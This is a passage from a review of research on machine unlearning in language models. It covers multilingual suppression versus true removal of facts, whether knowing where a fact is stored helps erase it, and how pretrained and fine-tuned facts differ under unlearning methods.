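Li and colleagues report no retain-only comparison, further training or attempt to cancel the effect in any language for the models with a changed middle layer. Xiang and colleagues cancelled a suppression signal and restored facts in five languages, but their unlearning could change every layer. Lizzo and Heck leave recovery attempts to future work.

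After Skow and colleagues applied RMU to the eighth layer, close to Li and colleagues' layer 9, every model they checked still gave access to the facts above the retain-only level in at least one held-out language. The change near the middle had therefore not removed the facts from those models.

Li and colleagues' chemistry results are harder to interpret because accuracy collapsed in all seven languages. The knowledge could be gone, or a single block could be hiding it in every language. To distinguish these possibilities, someone could estimate a correction from English questions, as Xiang and colleagues did, and apply it to Hindi questions. If the correct Hindi answers returned, the knowledge must have survived behind a shared block. A failure would be less informative, since RMU may disturb each language's states differently.

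### Does knowing where a fact is stored help?

Durable removal seems to require finding and changing the weights that hold a fact. Evidence from model editing casts doubt on this approach, because Hase and colleagues found almost no connection between where GPT-J appeared to store a fact and where edits to that fact worked best. They also explain why a successful edit at a suspected location is weak evidence that the fact is stored there. It doesn't show that edits succeed in proportion to the evidence of storage, that changing this location is necessary, or that no other location would be better. The case for layer 9 in Llama is weak on the last two points, because SimNPO worked about as well at layer 3 and RMU worked better at layer 16.

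In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee and colleagues reject the assumption that "parameter locality is inherently indicative of effective knowledge removal". They argue that earlier studies of localised unlearning methods did not measure the trade-off between forgetting and retention thoroughly enough.

*CLUE* (2025) compares unlearning methods on hazardous-knowledge questions and finds that those that first select which weights to change preserve far more of a model's other abilities than gradient ascent or NPO do. It attributes this to selection sparing neurons needed for other tasks. The result is useful to developers who want to limit side effects, but it doesn't show whether the knowledge was removed. Some of the advantage might also come from changing fewer weights, regardless of where they are.

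Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) test removal more directly in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*. They identified several hundred vectors in the weights of two open models that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely altered these vectors and mostly suppressed their use. Directly damaging the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made it harder to extract through adversarial attacks. So for at least some concepts, changing the suspected storage site makes forgetting more robust than ordinary unlearning does.

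Judging unlearning by whether it changed the weights that some search method picked out risks circularity, as Boglioni and colleagues point out, because if the search method is wrong, the verdict will be too. Their *LACUNA* models avoid this because the location of each detail is known in advance. They also tested AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which look for the relevant parts of the model before changing them, but neither targeted the right weights any better than SimNPO did. After further training on other people's details, models treated with either method also leaked more of the forgotten e-mail addresses, while those treated with gradient difference restricted to the correct weights leaked the fewest.

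This suggests that Hase and Lee were right about the available search methods, but that knowing the true location would still help, at least for some kinds of detail. The setting was favourable, though, because the details to forget and those to keep were always of different types, such as e-mail addresses and birth cities. This choice was made because some methods did poorly when the types were the same. Real requests would often involve deleting one person's address and keeping another's. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that it may be better to confine sensitive data to known weights during training than to search for it afterwards.

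*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) takes an intermediate position. It uses evidence about where a fact is stored as one input when deciding which weights to update, and it allows that decision to change as unlearning proceeds. This suits the multilingual problem because changing an early shared layer, as Li and colleagues did, is a sensible way to block a fact in every language, but deleting the fact might mean changing later layers instead.

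Other work aims for durability without relying on where in the model the forgetting acts. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes the forgetting produced by its method, JensUn, as "almost irreversible". The test facts come from pretraining and cover lesser-known history, such as the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. These topics were chosen to be less entangled with the rest of the training text than a subject like Harry Potter, so success with them may not carry over to the most famous subjects.

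### Facts from pretraining

Most of the multilingual evidence concerns facts that researchers had recently taught a model or reinforced by fine-tuning, and these may be unusually easy to lose. Ren and colleagues note that fine-tuned models are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which further training on almost anything weakens what they learned before. Some of what looks like successful unlearning may just be catastrophic forgetting.

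Ordinary forgetting during training can also block facts without removing them. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) tracks a pretrained model's recall of old facts while it learns new ones with unrelated answers. When the new facts were about invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed before the model had learned almost any of the new ones, then recovered as training continued and later declined again. The study attributes the collapse to a shared shift in the hidden states that training first introduces and then reverses. A test during the collapse would have suggested that the old facts were gone, when many were only temporarily inaccessible. When the new facts were about real entities, recall of the old ones never recovered.

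Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) compare the two kinds of knowledge most directly in *Anatomy of Unlearning*. They collected 28,600 facts that Llama-3.1-8B already knew and ranked them by popularity, measured as the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on the fact's subject or its answer. They then fine-tuned a second version of the model on all these facts, and had both versions unlearn either the rarest or the most popular 5% of the facts about cities. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, so lower scores mean more forgetting.

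| Facts and model | Before | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, pretrained | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Rare, also fine-tuned | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Popular, pretrained | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Popular, also fine-tuned | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

With the same training settings, unlearning popular facts worked in the fine-tuned model but had the opposite effect in the pretrained one. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest that the unlearning in effect trained the pretrained model further on familiar material. That model may also have begun to answer more briefly, which would have increased its word overlap with short correct answers without any change in the facts it stored.

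They conclude that popular facts are harder to erase, but this was true only of the pretrained model. In the fine-tuned model, all three methods lowered scores for popular facts more than scores for rare ones. Gradient ascent on popular facts also did more damage to retained facts, whose score fell from 0.99 to 0.73, compared with 0.93 after gradient ascent on rare facts.

Li and colleagues' chemistry experiment resembles the fine-tuned rows, because Llama had presumably been trained on plenty of chemistry before they fine-tuned it on the test questions. In those rows, gradient ascent lowered the score for popular facts to 0.21, well below the pretrained level of about 0.77. Unlearning therefore did more than reverse the fine-tuning, and also affected facts the model could recall before it. Borisiuk and colleagues ran no recovery test, so those facts could have been either removed or blocked.

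*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) finds a similar contrast in models that process images and text. It pairs real faces with invented identities, and real landmarks with fictitious ones, and teaches the model the invented items by fine-tuning. During unlearning, knowledge of the invented items collapsed much faster than knowledge of the real ones. Invented facts have few connections to anything else the model knows, and the study suggests that unlearning them may do little more than reverse the fine-tuning. Lizzo and Heck likewise caution that models may represent real personal information from pretraining differently from TOFU's fictitious authors.

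Little is known about how model size affects any of this. Borisiuk and colleagues used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work, and Li and colleagues' largest model had 8 billion. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) offers a way to study size and frequency together. Models of several sizes are trained from scratch on invented biographies, with some repeated more often than others, and then made to unlearn some of the biographies. Boglioni and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that some data are inherently harder to unlearn.

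It is unclear whether larger multilingual models share more knowledge between languages or less. Gaber and colleagues found that facts passed between languages more readily in their largest model, while Lim and colleagues suspect that large models store knowledge separately for each language. Separate stores would widen the difference between blocking a fact and removing it. Blocking a person's shared representation could make every copy of a fact inaccessible at once, but removal would require finding and deleting each copy.
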